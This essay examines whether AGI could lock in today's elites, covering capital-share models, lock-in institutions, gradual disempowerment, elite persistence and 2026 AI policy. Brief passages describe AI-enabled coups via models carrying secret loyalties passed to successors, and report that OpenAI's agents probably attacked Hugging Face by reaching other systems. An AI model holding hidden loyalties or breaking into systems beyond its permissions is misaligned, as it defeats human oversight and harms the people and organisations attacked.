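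The second route requires investors to keep finding it worthwhile to add capital. AI equipment loses value quickly because better equipment replaces it, and Albrecht considers a loss of 30 per cent a year plausible. If savers also want a 3 per cent annual return for waiting to spend their money, each new machine has to produce output worth at least 33 per cent of its price every year, however many machines already exist. The fast progress that makes AI good at replacing workers also makes last year's AI obsolete, which raises the required return. If returns fall below that level, capital stops accumulating, perhaps with capital receiving 70 or 80 per cent of income and workers the rest.

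A robot factory that could build a copy of itself in a year would clear the hurdle easily at first. Eventually it would run short of land or energy, so Albrecht is probably right that returns cannot stay high forever. But this may not protect wages, because the income could go to the owners of the land and energy instead of workers. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for about 5 per cent of income today, and expect that share to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world.

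Society could also become rigid long before wages vanished. In the savings model, all wages together are worth the capital stock multiplied by the ratio of labour's share of income to capital's share. With 60 per cent of income going to labour, wages are worth 1.5 times all capital, and they are spread much more evenly than capital is. If labour's share fell to 20 per cent, wages would be worth only a quarter of all capital. People could still rise through their work, but many fewer would rise very far.

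Albrecht also rejects Trammell and Patel's remedy, a global tax on capital whose rate rises with wealth. If savers refuse to accept a lower return after tax, they will invest less until the return before tax rises enough to compensate them, and workers with fewer machines will earn lower wages. This is a serious problem during a transition in which most people still live on wages, but it matters much less in the extreme case, where there are hardly any wages.

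### How institutions could last for millions of years

Economic advantage alone cannot produce lock-in, because wars and revolutions have always destroyed fortunes eventually. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines whether AGI could end such upheavals. It claims that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed goals without losing any information, to build institutions of AIs that pursue those goals faithfully, and to defend such an institution for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up.

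Preserving the goals is the easiest part. A computer can store data in several copies and go by the majority. If each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of an error at a given point, the majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and with five copies about 0.001 per cent. The institution could also store entire AI minds that understood its founders' wishes, and ask them about situations the founders never imagined.

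Keeping the AIs loyal is harder, because a system that learns from experience might gradually change its values. An institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision, or have many copies with different experiences vote. A sufficiently conservative institution could also forbid any line of thought that seemed likely to change the AIs' values, even if that meant ending philosophy or technological progress.

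AGI could also remove the things that have brought down governments in the past:

| Source of change | Example from the past | How AGI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death | Succession changed Soviet and Chinese policy | AIs do not age, and copies can replace lost ones |
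| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A dominant group could outmatch whoever used an invention against it |
| Rebellion | Soldiers launched coups or let them happen | Loyal AIs could replace the soldiers |

Ageing may have only a small effect on how long dictators stay in power. According to an analysis by Anders Sandberg that the paper cites, the average dictator would rule for only four more years if people did not age.

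An institution with a 0.1 per cent chance of collapse each year has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be below about one in 1.4 million. An aristocracy could have a yearly risk of about 0.7 per cent, 10,000 times higher, and still have an even chance of lasting a century. So society could calcify for several lifetimes without most of the technology in the paper.

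Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman stress that they are discussing what is feasible, not what is likely. They are confident that information could last and that a dominant institution could defend itself, but less sure that AIs' values would stay fixed. They don't claim that anyone will gain such dominance or want to use it this way. A company with the best model and a few trillion dollars would be far from the position they describe, because it would still have competitors and be subject to a government.

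They give some reasons to take the possibility seriously. A ruling group could make itself secure for a few decades and improve its security later, so nobody would have to plan for a million years at the start. And if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state that is almost impossible to leave, it will probably enter one eventually. A chance of 0.1 per cent a year gives a 63 per cent chance over 1,000 years. However, the yearly chance need not stay fixed, and people who noticed the danger could reduce it.

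### Inefficient institutions without rivals

An institution that nobody can replace doesn't have to be well run. In 1935 the economist John Hicks wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". He thought monopolists would often not bother to maximize profit, because the extra money wasn't worth the trouble. George Stigler, who led the criticism of Leibenstein's X-inefficiency, believed that monopolists pursue efficiency as vigorously as competitors do, but the Minneapolis Fed's *The Costs of Monopoly* notes that this belief rests on logic rather than evidence. The copper mines in Leibenstein's example were slow to adopt locomotives that cut costs by two-thirds, which fits Hicks's view better than Stigler's.

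L Rudolf L later extended this idea to whole societies. The longer a social order lasts, the better people become at exploiting its rules and winning rewards without doing what the rewards were meant to encourage. In the past, a society that decayed too far collapsed or lost a war, and the conquerors brought new rules. If AI keeps the economy running and prevents invasion, the decay could continue indefinitely.

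The economist Robin Hanson has a similar worry about world government. According to *Will World Government Rot?*, firms, empires and over-concentrated industries tend to decay, while open competition tends to renew itself. *World Government* points out that a world government would face no outside threats, so it could survive even if it did harm. Hanson also expects such a government to promise more than it can deliver, which might weaken it from within. *Dangers of Competent Governance* adds that even a capable government could make matters worse, because places with less need to compete could become more dysfunctional.

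In the first section's formula, the large firm had 4 units of resources and a result of 1.6, so a perfectly efficient rival with 2 units would overtake it. If the firm could keep every rival below 0.01 units, its efficiency could decay to 0.0025, with 99.75 per cent of its resources wasted, before any of them caught up.

This weakens the objection that began the LessWrong exchange. Large companies use people badly, but their waste protects society from permanent rule only while someone else can gather enough resources to exploit it. This also makes L Rudolf L's claim that AI will reduce bureaucracy less important to his conclusion about society. AI might make good management easy, but an institution without rivals could still neglect to use it, as Leibenstein's managers neglected methods they already knew.

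The savings model assumes the opposite conditions. If badly run funds earn 15 per cent while others earn 20, then at a 60 per cent saving rate the owners of the badly run funds lose half their wealth relative to other owners every 23 years. Inefficient owners could therefore keep their position only by holding their rivals down. The part of the institution that watches for challengers would have to stay competent while the rest decayed. Equatorial Guinea suggests that this can happen, at least for several decades. According to Eibl and Hertog, its state barely exists outside the security services, yet the same man has ruled it since the 1970s.

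## The case that today's incumbents would lose power after AGI

The companies and families with the most power when AGI arrives might lose it. Some other resource could become more valuable than AI, competitors could push the price of AI down to its cost, or owners could lose control of the AI systems that run their property. Each would hurt incumbents, but they differ a lot in whether anyone new could take the incumbents' place.

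### Income goes to whatever is scarce

Another commenter on L Rudolf L's essay agreed that AI would replace labour and make the future more unequal, but didn't expect that future to be static. They argued that once labour is cheap, income should go to whoever owns whichever input limits production next. Their main example was Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on and was worth more than any company competing directly to build the best AI. Chip production in turn depends on factories, electricity and rare earth minerals.

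A small example shows how income could move. Suppose customers buy 20 − *p* units of an online service at a price of *p*. Each unit needs one unit of computing power, which costs data centres 2 to provide, and they can provide up to 12 units. At first only one company has engineers who can write the software. It charges 11 and sells 9 units, which leaves the data centres with spare capacity. They compete until the price of computing power falls to 2, so they make no profit and the software company makes 81.

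Then AI lets anyone write the same software for almost nothing. New sellers undercut the company until all the computing power is in use, at 12 units and a price of 8. No one earns anything from the software anymore, and the owners of computing power make 72.

| Situation | Software company's profit | Computing owners' profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software is hard to write | 81 | 0 | 40.5 |
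| Anyone can write it, computing power is limited | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| Anyone can write it, computing power is plentiful | 0 | 0 | 162 |

If a shortage of electricity prevents anyone from building more data centres, much of the 72 will go to power companies, or to people who own land with a connection to the grid. They will receive this money only until someone ends the shortage, but that can take years, and they can become very rich in the meantime.

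L Rudolf L replied that chip factories and power stations are capital too. The commenter answered that ice cream trucks are also capital, but owning one is very different from owning a rare earth refinery. I think both are right. People without capital would still be shut out, as L Rudolf L fears, but which capital owners hold the most power could change.

How much owners change places depends on how widely they have spread their money. In the example, a founder who owns only the software company goes from 81 to nothing, while a family that owns half of everything goes only from 40.5 to 36. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own both software and data centres, so they are less exposed than OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing power. The bottleneck argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that today's leading AI companies will keep their lead, but a weaker reason to expect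 new rich families. Land might be a partial exception, since many families of modest means own a little land under their house.

The commenter also expected incumbents to fight one another. Walmart and most of Amazon's business depend on ordinary consumers, Apple sells them phones, and Google and Meta sell advertising that reaches them. If people lost their wages, these companies would lose their customers, so they have a reason to oppose anyone who profits from a poorer population.

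That shared interest may not stop any of them from replacing workers. Suppose ten equal companies sell to one another's employees, and one of them saves $40,000 by replacing a $50,000 worker with AI that costs $10,000. If the worker had spent the whole wage evenly among the ten, that company loses only $5,000 in sales, while the other nine together lose $45,000. If all ten do the same, each saves $40,000 but loses $50,000 in sales. This ignores whatever the companies save by selling less. Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas have a formal model of this problem, in which only a tax on automation solves it.

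### Whether the first developer keeps the gains

*The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026) includes Falk and Tsoukalas's model in a longer argument that the prize for reaching AGI first is an illusion. Graylin, a technology executive and investor, writes that many AI executives and investors expect the winner to collect roughly what employers now pay office workers, about $9 trillion a year in the United States and $30 trillion worldwide. SpaceX, which owns xAI, told investors that its potential market was $28.5 trillion, with about 80 per cent of it, or almost $23 trillion, in business applications. Because the world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion on IT and software, Graylin concludes that the rest of that business market must be wages.

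The price a developer can charge depends on the next-best model. Suppose the leading developer's AI does work worth $50,000 a year to an employer and costs $5,000 to run. Without competition, the leader could charge almost $50,000. But suppose a rival sells an older model that does 90 per cent as much, for the $5,000 it costs to run. An employer gains $40,000 by using the older model, so the leader can charge at most $10,000. Its model is worth $45,000 after running costs, of which the leader keeps $5,000. If the older model's work were worth only $10,000, the leader could charge $45,000 and keep $40,000.

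So the size of the windfall depends on how good a substitute the older model is. Graylin believes the substitutes are close and very cheap. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, cost $0.87 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $30 for GPT-5.5. He also cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. But on the harder tests of October 2026, open-weight models were much further behind the leader. A small gap can also matter more than it seems, because a legal contract that is 90 per cent right may be worthless.

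Graylin and two co-authors studied 51 successful uses of AI in companies. Median productivity rose by 71 per cent where AI agents passed only difficult cases to people, and by 30 per cent where people approved each step. Graylin argues that the companies using the AI keep this gain until competition forces them to pass it on to their customers. That is plausible, but productivity figures alone don't show how much of the gain went to the AI's developer, and the study left out failures.

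His historical example is Cisco, which made equipment for the early internet. In March 2000 it was the most valuable company in the world, at about $555 billion. Its shares then lost more than 85 per cent of their value in two years and did not return to their peak until December 2025, even though the internet grew as its supporters had predicted. But Cisco's fall mainly shows that investors had paid too much. Its revenue kept growing, and the collapse in its shares did not depend on competitors copying its products.

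The obvious objection is that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $44 billion in May 2026. Graylin attributed this to a rush to try AI agents and expected it to fade as customers found substitutes. Investors evidently disagreed when the company went public that November, although it was still losing money and had just cut the price of its best model. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 works out to about $44 billion a year, or 0.15 per cent of the world's office wages. No developer had received anything like the windfall by the end of 2026, though none had AGI to sell.

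Expected AI profits can change who is rich even if they never arrive. Anthropic's founders are rich because of what investors expect the company to earn. Founders who sell shares before those expectations are disappointed keep the money, and the buyers take the loss. Established firms such as Alphabet and Amazon would also lose, because gains on their stakes in private AI companies made up nearly 60 per cent of their income in the first quarter of 2026.

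If Graylin is right, AI developers will not become rich enough to dominate everyone else, and people will get very good AI for little money. That would improve their lives without necessarily raising their position in society. If everyone has the same cheap AI, a person who also owns land or power stations is still ahead of one who owns nothing. In the software example, the income went to the owners of computing power because AI was cheap.

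### How owners could lose control

Owners could also keep all their shares but lose the power that comes with them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen even if no AI plans to take over.

Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want. People deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Governments and companies also look after people because they need them, as L Rudolf L argued too. Kulveit and colleagues think this need matters more, and is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and workers receive about 60 per cent of its income. If AI did the work, both figures could fall, and AI-run companies could increasingly produce for one another.

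This resembles the intelligence curse, except that Kulveit and colleagues expect even the people at the top to give up their power, one decision at a time. A company whose directors review every important choice its AI makes will be slower than a competitor whose directors don't. If this lowered their returns even slightly, the careful owners would gradually lose most of their share of all wealth, as in the earlier savings model. The less careful companies could spend some of their growing wealth lobbying for looser rules, which would put careful companies at an even greater disadvantage. Eventually the AI systems might make so many decisions so quickly that nobody could check them.

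Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people could lose power. In *relative disempowerment*, people become richer, but AI directs a growing share of the economy for purposes that have little to do with them. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is very rich.

The pressure to hand over decisions depends on competition. An owner with no rivals could accept a lower return and keep checking decisions. Today's AI companies would face strong pressure because they overtake one another every few months, but the kind of dominant institution that could last for millions of years would face little.

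In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge reaches a similar conclusion from the history of the aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and ran the government. Factories and railways needed enormous investment, so the landowners should have been well placed to profit. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor figures, even in many countries that had no revolution.

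He gives several reasons why people who own capital could go the same way:

- New kinds of capital replaced the old. Factories earned far more than farmland, and experience with land was of little use in choosing factories.
- Investors could not simply buy a share of everything, since much of the growth was in new businesses that needed little outside money.
- Landlords did not know how much a factory on their land would earn, so they could not raise the rent enough to take all the profit.
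- The people who ran a business knew much more about it than its investors did and had more control over it. AI managers would have an even larger advantage.

Even a small loss adds up. If the original owners let a fraction *ℓ* of their share of the economy slip to newcomers in each round of growth, then after *n* rounds they have:

(1 − *ℓ*)^*n*

If the owners lose 1 per cent of their share each round, it halves after 69 rounds, or in fewer than seven if they lose 10 per cent. Faster growth shortens the rounds, so it would speed up the decline even while the owners became richer in absolute terms.

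This calculation assumes that people never regain any of the share they lose. If people lose 1 per cent of their share to AIs each round and AIs lose 0.5 per cent of theirs to people, for example through taxes or land rents, people's share settles at 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or one third. That would still be a large loss of control, but people would keep a substantial part of the economy indefinitely.

A more serious problem is that the industrialists who displaced the landowners were people who could own property, whereas an AI system that belongs to a company adds to that company's wealth, however clever it is. This is why Christiano thought that owners might keep control of machines. Beren Millidge himself sees little commercial reason to build AIs that act for themselves. He thinks they would come from mistakes, hostile people or companies gradually letting AI do more unsupervised. His history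 is therefore good evidence that owners can lose their position to newcomers, but little evidence about whether those newcomers would be AIs.

Control might instead pass to the few people who give the AIs their instructions. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Scott Alexander helped write, a committee of government and business leaders controls the most advanced AI. In a LessWrong discussion of *On Owning Galaxies*, a commenter argued that this committee had replaced shareholders as the ruling class, much as industrialists had replaced the aristocracy. Alexander answered that money still matters in that ending and that billionaires become trillionaires, but he also quoted the scenario's statement that every tycoon ranks below the tiny circle in control.

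None of this would open society to newcomers. A child born to poor parents would have no better chance of joining a committee that controls the AIs than of becoming a major shareholder, and if the AIs themselves held power, no human could join them. One LessWrong reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* was not troubled by a peaceful transfer to AIs and compared it to leaving the future to one's children. Someone who agrees might welcome such a future, but it would leave as little room for human ambition as the static society L Rudolf L describes.

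### What became of earlier elites

Elite families have been harder to dislodge than the fall of the aristocracy suggests, so technological change may not always break up a fixed order.

*Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) compared people who lived in Florence in 1427 with people who had the same surnames there in 2011. It estimated an earnings elasticity of about 0.04, so a family whose ancestors earned ten times as much as another's would earn about 10 per cent more today. Real wealth persisted more strongly. According to VoxEU's *What's your (sur)name?*, people were also more likely to be lawyers, bankers, doctors, pharmacists or goldsmiths if those occupations had been common among people with their surname in 1427.

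A figure of 0.04 is small, but much larger than the usual models predict. If each generation passed on half of its advantage, only about a millionth would be left after 20 generations. For 4 per cent to survive, each generation has to pass on about 85 per cent. Shared surnames do not prove descent, and the data omit families that died out or moved away, although Barone and Mocetti report that their results held up when they tested for both problems. Still, a tenfold advantage that shrinks to one of 10 per cent in six centuries is not permanent, so Florence supports the claim that old elites lose their position, though slowly.

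China is a harder test because its government deliberately tried to destroy the old elite. In *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (2020), Alesina, Seror and colleagues studied the grandchildren of people who belonged to the elite before the Communist Revolution. Almost half a century after the Communist and Cultural Revolutions, these grandchildren earned 16 per cent more than people from other families and had over 11 per cent more years of schooling. Their families had lost their privileges but passed on knowledge, skills and values, and their kinship networks had survived. NBER's *Riches to Rags and Back Again* gives the example of the founder of GOME Electronics, whose father inherited nothing and had no formal education. The founder collected rubbish as a child, won a place at a prestigious university and became one of the richest men in China.

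The economists Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson found a similar recovery in the American South. They used census records to compare white families who were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in enslaved people. Emancipation cost the larger slaveholders much more. Their sons had almost caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had completely by 1940. Marriages and connections with other elite families may have helped them more than inherited skills did.

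An old elite can lose power completely while its grandchildren remain a little better off than their neighbours, so these findings do not mean that old elites stay in charge. Most of the people who governed China after 1949 were not old landowners, and earning 16 per cent more than average does not give anyone power over the state.

The studies are also a poor guide to a world with labour-replacing AI, which might end both the fall and the partial recovery they describe. In China, education was one way families recovered, but it would be worth much less once AI did most paid work. A family that lost its property might then have only its connections to help it recover. A family that kept its property would no longer have to fear able newcomers, who used to rise through the same schools and professions.

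### Permanent inequality in a very rich world

Alexander thinks that well-off people worry too much about their place in such a society. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he mocks the popular Silicon Valley idea that people have only a few years to become rich before they join a "permanent underclass". He argues that savings won't matter if AI destroys humanity, and that almost everyone will be fine if it makes the world unimaginably rich. Even under an oligarchy, he says, the worst outcome would be to own a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth.

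He gave a more sober version in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows 100-fold, someone with $25,000 in shares today would have $2.5 million, and people with no savings could live as well as now if the rich or the government redistributed 1 per cent of all wealth. With million-fold growth, 0.0001 per cent would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government. He also doubts that people need to work for an AI company to benefit from its success, because they can buy shares in one.

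This calculation holds only if the things people need become cheaper relative to total wealth. Suppose a family spends $50,000 a year, half of it on housing and energy. If the economy grows 100-fold and land and energy prices rise as much, the same life will cost about $2.5 million a year. The family will then need about half of its original share of the economy, so 1 per cent of that share will be far too little. This is an extreme case, because AI would probably make energy easier to produce, but it is the one Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment.

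A LessWrong commenter objected that the moon argument relies on the generosity of the rich. Some powerful people enjoy giving, but others enjoy dominating people, so in a world with huge differences in power, even if some people had a generous owner, others would live under someone much worse. Another participant replied that today's governments keep welfare recipients and prisoners alive despite presumably not needing them economically. However, those governments still answer to voters, and their officials need other people's cooperation.

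Amodei's pledge shows how much the value of redistribution depends on growth. If he owns a seventh of the founders' stake of nearly $150 billion in Anthropic, a tenth of his share would give everyone on Earth about 26 cents. After 100-fold growth it would be $26, and after million-fold growth about $260,000. Most redistribution today doesn't depend on generosity, because governments collect taxes whether or not the rich want to pay. Alexander's estimate is quite plausible if governments keep doing this. If they stop, people will have to rely on the charitable 2 per cent, which the rich could withdraw at any time.

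Alexander concedes that coups, oligarchy and gradual disempowerment are serious dangers, but he sees them as threats to freedom and democracy, not as reasons to fear being poor. He therefore disagrees with L Rudolf L less than he seems to, since L Rudolf L also worried mainly about power.

Alexander's earlier essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, suggests that age could eventually matter more than class. He imagines that everyone receives $50,000 a year and that investments grow 1,000-fold in the first year. Someone who invests half of the first payment would have $25 million a year later. If returns then fell, people born afterwards could never catch up. Today's rich would share the top with billions of ordinary people who were alive early enough to invest.

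Permanent inequality may also depend on rules that people have not yet chosen. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* responds to a scenario in which people can trade their claims to space for property on Earth. The wealthy end up in control because they can buy up other people's galaxies, and a permanent underclass forms, although its members are rich by 2026 standards. The paper argues that the system's designers could forbid this trade. People who could not sell their claims would have less to spend at first, but would not depend on charity later.

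## Whether governments protect or weaken the leading firms

No AI developer has recently kept the best model for long, so competition alone seems unlikely to make anyone's lead permanent. A government could make a lead permanent by keeping newcomers out, or it could tax, regulate or break up the leading companies.

### Why politics can make a lead last

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few companies can often beat a much larger public in politics. Suppose a rule would bring six companies $100 million each and cost 200 million customers $5 each. The customers would lose $1 billion in total, more than the $600 million the companies would gain. The rule could still pass, because each company has good reason to spend millions lobbying for it and hardly any customer will spend an afternoon fighting it to save $5.

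In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson argued that lobbies accumulate in stable countries and slow growth by protecting old ways of working. He thought West Germany and Japan grew so fast after the Second World War partly because defeat had destroyed their lobbies. If AGI made institutions last much longer by preventing wars and revolutions, lobbies could keep accumulating.

So far, the theory fits AI only partly. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, which *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes as a defeat for technology companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in a November 2026 NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. People who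 fear for their jobs have much more at stake than $5. Companies will probably have more influence over details that few voters follow, such as what an auditor has to check.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson studied rulers instead of lobbies in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). A new technology can make a country richer but weaken its ruler, who may block it for that reason. They call this the *political replacement effect*, by analogy with Arrow's argument about monopolists. Suppose staying in power is worth 100 to a ruler, and a new technology would bring in 5 more in taxes. The ruler allows the technology if it raises the chance of losing power by 2 percentage points, an expected loss of 2, but blocks it if it raises the chance by 20 points, an expected loss of 20.

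Very secure rulers have little reason to block change. Rulers with strong competitors also tend to allow it, because they would lose power anyway if the economy fell behind. Rulers who are neither very secure nor facing strong competitors are the most likely to block it. Acemoglu and Robinson's examples include the monarchs of Russia and Austria-Hungary, who held back railways and factories in the nineteenth century.

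They also argue that foreign threats discourage governments from blocking new technology. Rivalry between the United States and China should therefore make both governments reluctant to stop AI, but it need not make them welcome new AI companies. A ruler who depended on two or three developers for intelligence and weapons might fear that the opposition could use a newcomer's systems, and would then have a reason to protect those developers.

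### States, companies and coups

L Rudolf L expects states to remain the most powerful institutions. A LessWrong reader thought governments would at first control most resources. L Rudolf L replied that it made little difference to the main argument whether states or companies were in charge, since power would come from data centres in either case. L Rudolf L also said that competing states would not necessarily stop spending on people, because rivals can cooperate and a tiny fraction of a post-AGI economy might be enough to keep everyone prosperous.

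Whether governments protect or weaken leading firms matters a great deal to the firms themselves. Nvidia is one of the most valuable companies in the world. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 during a scandal over a relationship that raised security concerns. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Donald Trump had lobbied it directly, according to Lau and colleagues. The episode suggests that a president can informally influence even the largest companies, and that he may use this influence to protect an incumbent.

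Companies can also gain power over a state by selling to it. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, points out that a developer decides what its model will and won't do, so when a government agency relies on that model, some decisions about values pass from elected officials to the developer. They recommend that governments buy from several suppliers. The paper describes how this shift could happen but doesn't measure how much power has moved.

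*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize a state, possibly even an established democracy. Past coups needed many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all cooperate is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent. If AI replaces all but ten of them, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. The example exaggerates the difference, because real coups can survive some refusals and soldiers often join whichever side they expect to win.

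Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways AI could make a coup easier:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person instead of the law.
- Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty. The models might pass it on to their successors if they help to build them.
- A few people could have sole access to the best AI for hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

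Market competition protects mainly against exclusive access, since nobody has it if three developers have similar models. Restricted releases, such as OpenAI's limits on who can use its most advanced cyber abilities, keep dangerous tools from criminals but also concentrate access among fewer people. The paper's remedies include outside checks for secret loyalties and shared access to the most dangerous abilities, so that no single group controls them.

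A coup of this kind would freeze society even if the AI market stayed competitive, because the same people could keep ruling while developers overtook one another. The probability of such a coup is very hard to estimate, partly because AI could also make some coups harder, as L Rudolf L noted.

### The accord and the California law

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with Trump on what the White House calls "super intelligence". Its commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating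 them.

The accord had an obvious safety reason, since OpenAI's agents had probably attacked Hugging Face that July. Its controls are supposed to stop models from accessing other computer systems in unexpected ways. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards in place and aim to have board committees review their compliance.

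The accord doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it, so it should have almost no direct effect on entry. It could protect the signatories later if the government made it binding, which the White House was considering in September, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). If the required staff and audits cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.05 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, at its 2026 rate of roughly $44 billion a year, but 20 per cent for a startup with revenue of $100 million.

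California's SB 53 largely avoids this problem. The law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report serious safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI had asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead, but it welcomed the final law.

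Supporters of the law argue that outsiders cannot judge the danger from AI if developers keep their plans and accidents secret. A critic could answer that Anthropic and OpenAI already published such plans, so the law required little change from them and made their own practice the standard. I think the two companies' support is better evidence that the law is mild than that it keeps out competitors. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that would have covered the same companies, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

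### Proposals to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on developers to slow the growth of AI's abilities until safety research could catch up. He proposed starting with independent evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination between companies and then between countries. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

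Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives his two main reasons. AI was speeding up AI research, so new models were arriving faster than people could learn to test and control them, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that existing safeguards were inadequate. A developer that slows down alone may lose its place. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, describes a July statement about competitive pressure in which senior employees of several AI laboratories had made a similar point.

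Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, so Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), replied that AI companies wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was suspicious that companies were asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, which reports both comments, adds that OpenAI's chief lobbyist and several antitrust experts saw no need for a waiver.

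In principle, a pact to slow down could protect the leaders or weaken them, depending on whom it binds. Suppose the leaders' useful compute is growing 15-fold a year and a challenger is four months behind. The leaders then have about 2.5 times as much useful compute as the challenger.

| Who slows to threefold growth | What happens to the challenger |
|---|---|
| Nobody | It stays four months behind |
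| Only the leaders | It catches up in about seven months |
| Everyone | It ends up about ten months behind |

If only the leaders slow down, the challenger gains a factor of 5 on them each year and soon closes the gap. If a law slows everyone, the leaders keep their 2.5-fold advantage, but the challenger now needs ten months to grow 2.5-fold. A private pact among the leaders is therefore a poor way to keep competitors out, unless they also control something the challengers need, such as chips. A government-enforced slowdown for everyone would protect the existing order much better, although it might also be much safer.

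A private pact could still harm customers. On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent company over the alleged agreement. They accept that each company may slow down on its own but argue that competitors may not agree to do so. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) still described the case as a proposed class action in November.

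The administration was also critical of the idea. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Existing safe harbours for joint research protect companies only partly, according to Holland & Knight. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation needed any special protection.

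### Rules that fall mainly on large developers

Illinois's audit requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Other measures set their thresholds by the amount of computing used to develop a model, and some combine both criteria. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that uses both, which a state legislator proposed and the White House opposed.

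| Measure | Developers it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations in training, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| Utah HB 286 | Over 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties from $500 million in revenue | Died in the state Senate |
| FRONTIER Act, in the US House | Over 10^26 operations | Not law, and under revision |
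| EU AI Act, strictest rules for general-purpose models | Normally over 10^25 operations | European Commission able to enforce them since August 2026 |

A limit of 10^26 operations exempts most startups. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model at the limit takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $140 million. A company that can afford this can probably afford a safety report. But the limit will apply to more companies as training runs grow. At the historical growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, a developer that used 10^25 operations for its latest model would cross the limit in about 20 months.

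A revenue limit moves more slowly, but a company faces the full compliance cost as soon as it crosses the limit. If compliance costs $20 million, a company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million spends about 4 per cent of its revenue on the new duties. This could slightly discourage a growing company, though it seems unlikely to stop one from competing with Google.

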